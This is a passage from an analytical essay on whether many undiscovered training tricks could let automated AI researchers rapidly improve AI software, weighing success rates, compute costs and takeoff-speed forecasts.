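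Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives reasons an AI might get through that work faster than a larger human workforce. He argues that science scales very badly with the number of scientists, partly because each one needs years of schooling and can share ideas only through slow channels like speech. An AI could copy its skills directly. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software and so become better researchers, while the amount of hardware stays the same.

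Together, these claims form the overhang argument that simple tricks were found decades later than they could have been, so many more must remain undiscovered, and a fast enough researcher could find them quickly. None of these works contains the whole argument.

### Do long delays mean that many tricks are waiting?

If new tricks keep becoming possible, long delays in discovering them imply a large stock of undiscovered tricks. By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of items waiting equals the rate at which they arrive times their average wait. If two tricks a year become possible and people take an average of 20 years to discover each one, about 40 are undiscovered at any time. If discovery takes an average of three years, only about six are.

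The answer therefore depends on when we start counting. Someone could have written down $\max(0,x)$ in 1943, but a fix for shrinking gradients is of little use until people can train networks with many layers. The correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data took only two years, and it mattered little until training runs became very large. Forethought similarly argues that at today's scale, even a badly implemented transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so nobody could have overlooked it for long.

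Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took this view much further in 2018, in a passage that Byrnes quotes. He thought it plausible, though nobody can test it, that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could nearly match the state of the art in three years. That is 60 person-years of work, compared with the many thousands that the other school expects.

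The examples are also biased in two opposite ways. People remember the tricks that were found strikingly late and forget those found promptly, which makes the average wait between a trick becoming possible and being found look too long. But the examples also leave out tricks that nobody has found yet, some of which may have been possible for decades, and this could make the average wait look too short.

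In an online debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether leading projects still have easy improvements to find. Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that starts working only after someone tells its builders about LAMB or batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using averages over the batch. Christiano replied that this would happen all the time to individual projects but not at the state of the art, because the leading projects "have picked the low hanging fruit".

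LAMB turned out to be a poor example, since ordinary Adam later matched it. But Adam did so only without the errors in BERT's public code, so fixing those errors was an easy improvement that had been available. This counts somewhat against Christiano's reply, because BERT was a leading project.

### From published wins to a total

Estimating the total gain available from a list of published wins requires several corrections, starting with counting the failed attempts too. Success rates in strict tests and search logs range from below 1% to about 10%, but none of these is the rate for all published tricks. Zhao and colleagues, for example, chose their 19 changes to cover the main parts of the transformer and required each to have a published test on a model with at least 0.5 billion parameters. They note that the set is neither a census nor a random sample.

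The winners' gains must then be reduced, because selection and weak baselines inflate them. Finally, the combined gain must be set below the product of the separate gains, and one simple way is to raise that product to a power $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. When Gundlach and colleagues compared an LSTM with a modern transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7× but the measured total was 7.9×, so $\kappa = \ln 7.9/\ln 21.7 \approx 0.67$. Other measurements described earlier give values from about 0.2 to nearly 1.

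If $N$ is the number of tricks, $h$ the share that work and $g$ the true gain from each working trick, the total is

$$G = g^{\,\kappa h N}$$

These invented numbers show how the formula behaves. Suppose there are 1,000 tricks, each with a reported gain of 1.1×. If all of them worked and their gains multiplied perfectly, training would become about $10^{41}$ times as efficient, which is absurd. If one in 20 works, 50 tricks remain and the total gain is $1.1^{50} = 117$×. If the true gain from each is 1.05×, the total falls to 11.5×. If $\kappa = 2/3$ as well, it falls to 5.1×. The table shows other combinations, all with 50 working tricks.

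| True gain per trick | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = 2/3$ | $\kappa = 1/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10× | 117× | 24× | 3.3× |
| 1.05× | 11.5× | 5.1× | 1.8× |
| 1.02× | 2.7× | 1.9× | 1.3× |

The total is extremely sensitive to corrections because each one acts on the exponent. Halving the success rate replaces the total by its square root, and doubling it squares the total. With a true gain of 1.05× and $\kappa = 2/3$, a success rate of one in 50 gives 1.9×, and one in 10 gives 26×. It is therefore easy to reach 117× by mistake, but this calculation does not establish the true figure.

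The power $\kappa$ in the formula applies only when people measure each gain separately. In the NanoGPT speedrun, each record builds on the previous one, so the gains did multiply. The formula also assumes that every working trick gives the same gain. A single 2× improvement is worth about as much as seven 1.1× improvements, so a few large finds could matter more than all the small ones.

### The cost of finding them

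Small gains take many runs to detect. By the conversion given earlier, a 1.1× speedup lowers a language model's loss by about 0.5%, or roughly twice the standard deviation across seeds in Google's 2021 retest. Suppose a team wants only about one false win among the 950 useless tricks and an 80% chance of detecting each working one. If it knows the baseline's average loss exactly, it needs four runs per trick to detect a 1.1× speedup. A 1.05× speedup needs 14 runs, and a 1.02× speedup needs 83, because halving an effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it.

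Zhao and colleagues report that one run of their 1.2-billion-parameter model took about 16 hours on eight accelerators, or 128 accelerator-hours. At that rate, testing 1,000 tricks for gains of 1.1× would take about 0.5 million accelerator-hours, compared with 1.8 million for gains of 1.05× and 10.6 million for gains of 1.02×. Trying five learning rates for every trick would multiply these figures by five. Dropping the worst tricks after one run would save much of this compute but also lose some good tricks.

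A large developer could easily justify the first of these searches. DeepSeek's largest V4 model took about as much computation as 58,000 runs of this size. A 1.1× speedup would save 9% of that, or about 5,300 runs. Finding one trick takes around 80 runs if one in 20 succeeds. In a similar business example from Yudkowsky, paying $1 million to improve every process by 1% is a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company.

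Checking that a gain holds at scale takes much more compute than testing it at small scale. If the check uses 10% of the final run's compute, it uses more than the 9% that a 1.1× speedup saves. The developer can still save compute overall by testing several tricks together or using them in later models. Checking 50 tricks separately would take half of the final run's compute if each check used 1% of it, or 5% if each used 0.1%.

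The compute needed to find improvements therefore depends on how small an informative test can be. Eth and Davidson are optimistic that small tests can work, because OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how one recipe scales is easier than predicting which of two similar recipes will perform better. HybridNorm passed a strict test at 1.2 billion parameters but failed to train at 3 billion.

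### Why the supply could still be large

A low success rate does not matter much if attempts become easy to make. In the formula, only the product of $h$ and $N$ counts, so ten times as many attempts make up for a tenfold lower success rate. However, the extra attempts have to test different ideas, and many of GPT-5.5's variants in the speedrun did not.

Some good ideas also fail retests because of unsuitable settings or mistakes. If only half of the tricks that would work with proper tuning pass their retests, the true success rate is twice the measured one. In the example above, that would raise the total from 5.1× to 26×.

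The count also omits successes that companies keep secret. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", many around 1.2×, some around 2×, and a very few around 10×. He guessed that progress from them had reached about 4× a year. Reaching that with 1.2× improvements alone would take about eight a year, even if their gains multiplied fully.

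Byrnes, who quotes this passage, doubts the figure. At 4× a year, the gain over seven years would be about 16,000×, but Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm after the transformer have brought less than 10× since 2018. Amodei may have meant only the current rate, as some readers suggested. Byrnes also suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, communication between them lowers their utilization from 60% to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might count this as a 1.5× algorithmic gain, even though the chips are used no better than before. But Byrnes has never trained a language model, and Amodei has seen results that outsiders have not.

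The cost of matching GPT-2 provides a rough check. Karpathy's nanochat matched it for about 1/600 of what GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the saving could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 2.5× from fuller use of the hardware, and 5× from the learning algorithm. These factors are guesses chosen to show that the saving is compatible with modest algorithmic progress, and other divisions would fit equally well.

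Ideas that nobody has tried are harder to judge. The failures of published tricks are mainly evidence about small changes to standard networks, because researchers mostly tested those. Forethought suggests that more compute may make it possible to find new improvements whose gains are too small to notice in smaller runs. This could raise or lower estimates of future progress at constant compute, because past progress would have been slower without growing compute, but would also be a poorer guide to what those new improvements are.

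There may also be a lot of room for improvement in principle. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to $10^{26}$. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take $10^{28}$ operations to train. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times as efficient. They estimate that the total room for improvement after that point is six to 16 orders of magnitude, and say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

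The size of this gap does not show that small tricks could close it, since closing it might take an entirely new approach. Compounding also makes the task look easier than it is. If all gains multiplied perfectly, 145 tricks worth 1.1× each would improve efficiency a millionfold, and at a success rate of one in 20, finding them would take only 2,900 attempts. But this calculation assumes that the last trick is as easy to find and as helpful as the first.

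### Do ideas get harder to find?

In many fields, later improvements take more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Yudkowsky describes an extreme version, the "intelligence fizzle", as one of several positions in the debate. An AI that invests an amount of work $w$ in improving itself gets a return of only $\log(w)$. If $w = 100$, the return is 4.61. Reinvesting it raises the return to 4.65, where it stays. Yudkowsky sees no justification for expecting improvements to run out at any particular point. Each invention, such as the steam engine, can be made only once, yet new ones have kept coming. He was writing about intelligence in general, so this is at most indirect evidence about training tricks.

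Progress can speed up even while improvements get harder to find. Davidson and Houlden model the level of AI software $S$ as

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}, \qquad R \propto L^{\alpha}\,C^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is research labor, $C$ is the compute available for experiments, and $R$ is the research input they produce together. A $\lambda$ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. A positive $\beta$ means that improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Once AI does all the research, $L$ grows in proportion to $S$. With $C$ fixed, each doubling of $S$ then takes

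$$2^{\,p\,(1/r-1)}, \qquad p = \lambda\alpha, \quad r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last. With $p = 0.5$, for example, each doubling takes 94% as long as the previous one when $r = 1.2$, and 168% as long when $r = 0.4$. Davidson and Houlden use a range for $r$ from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and put the chance that progress would at first accelerate at about 60%.

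Progress can stay fast even as ideas get harder to find, as it has in computer chips. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for every doubling of total research spending, although the estimate may be too high. For image recognition software, the comparable figure is 1.4 doublings of efficiency (range 0.8 to 2.4).

These estimates are weak evidence about the supply of training tricks because they also cover other kinds of progress. Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts even faster improvement, about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. But this forecast is for catch-up progress, which means using less training compute to reach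 a capability that leading models already have. A developer that is catching up can copy methods and train on stronger models' answers, so it does not need to discover many new tricks.

### When researchers are plentiful and compute is not

The software estimates also come from years in which compute grew quickly. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that holding hardware constant might lower $r$ significantly, because better algorithms may have come largely from more and bigger experiments.

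The equation for $R$ shows how much this could matter. If $\alpha = 0.5$, a hundred times as much research labor with the same compute raises the research input only tenfold. If $\lambda$ is also 0.5, software improves only 3.2 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden stress that their formula depends on an assumption about how well labor can replace compute. If labor replaces compute less well than they assume, additional researchers would increasingly have to wait for experiments to finish.

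A low success rate makes the shortage of compute worse, since most of the compute goes to ideas that fail. Automated researchers would need to get better at choosing what to test. Raising the success rate from one in 20 to one in 10 would halve the compute needed for each discovery, however many researchers there are.

Eth and Davidson list several ways around the limit. Automated researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, design more informative experiments, and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also work on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts. More efficient training would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. But this last approach fails if experiments must grow with the best models to stay informative, as they would when testing for gains that appear only at scale.

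### A small stock and a fast takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A small supply of training tricks would make one route to a fast takeoff less likely, but many people expect one by other routes. Byrnes leans toward the view that researchers soon get close to the best possible efficiency for a given approach, but still expects a sudden takeoff because, in Byrnes's view, a different kind of AI will replace language models. This AI would need little compute to train, which would allow much faster experiments. Byrnes considers the history of language models weak evidence either way.

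In the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky's main example was human evolution. A fairly small change to a brain like a chimpanzee's produced a far more general intelligence, so a similar jump might be possible in AI. A long list of failed optimizers is hardly evidence against such a jump. Christiano expected progress to be smoother, but not necessarily slow. He thought that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

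The supply of tricks matters more to forecasts that extend recent software progress. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years. They expect the acceleration to last for at least several orders of magnitude of software improvement, but report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt it would last for more than one.

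With a true gain of 1.05× per trick, $\kappa = 2/3$ and a success rate of one in 20, a tenfold improvement would take about 71 working tricks and 1,400 attempts. A millionfold improvement would take about 425 tricks and 8,500 attempts, if later tricks were no harder to find. If small tricks become much scarcer after the first hundred or so, most of a millionfold improvement would have to come from better data, new architectures or something else that improves with scale.
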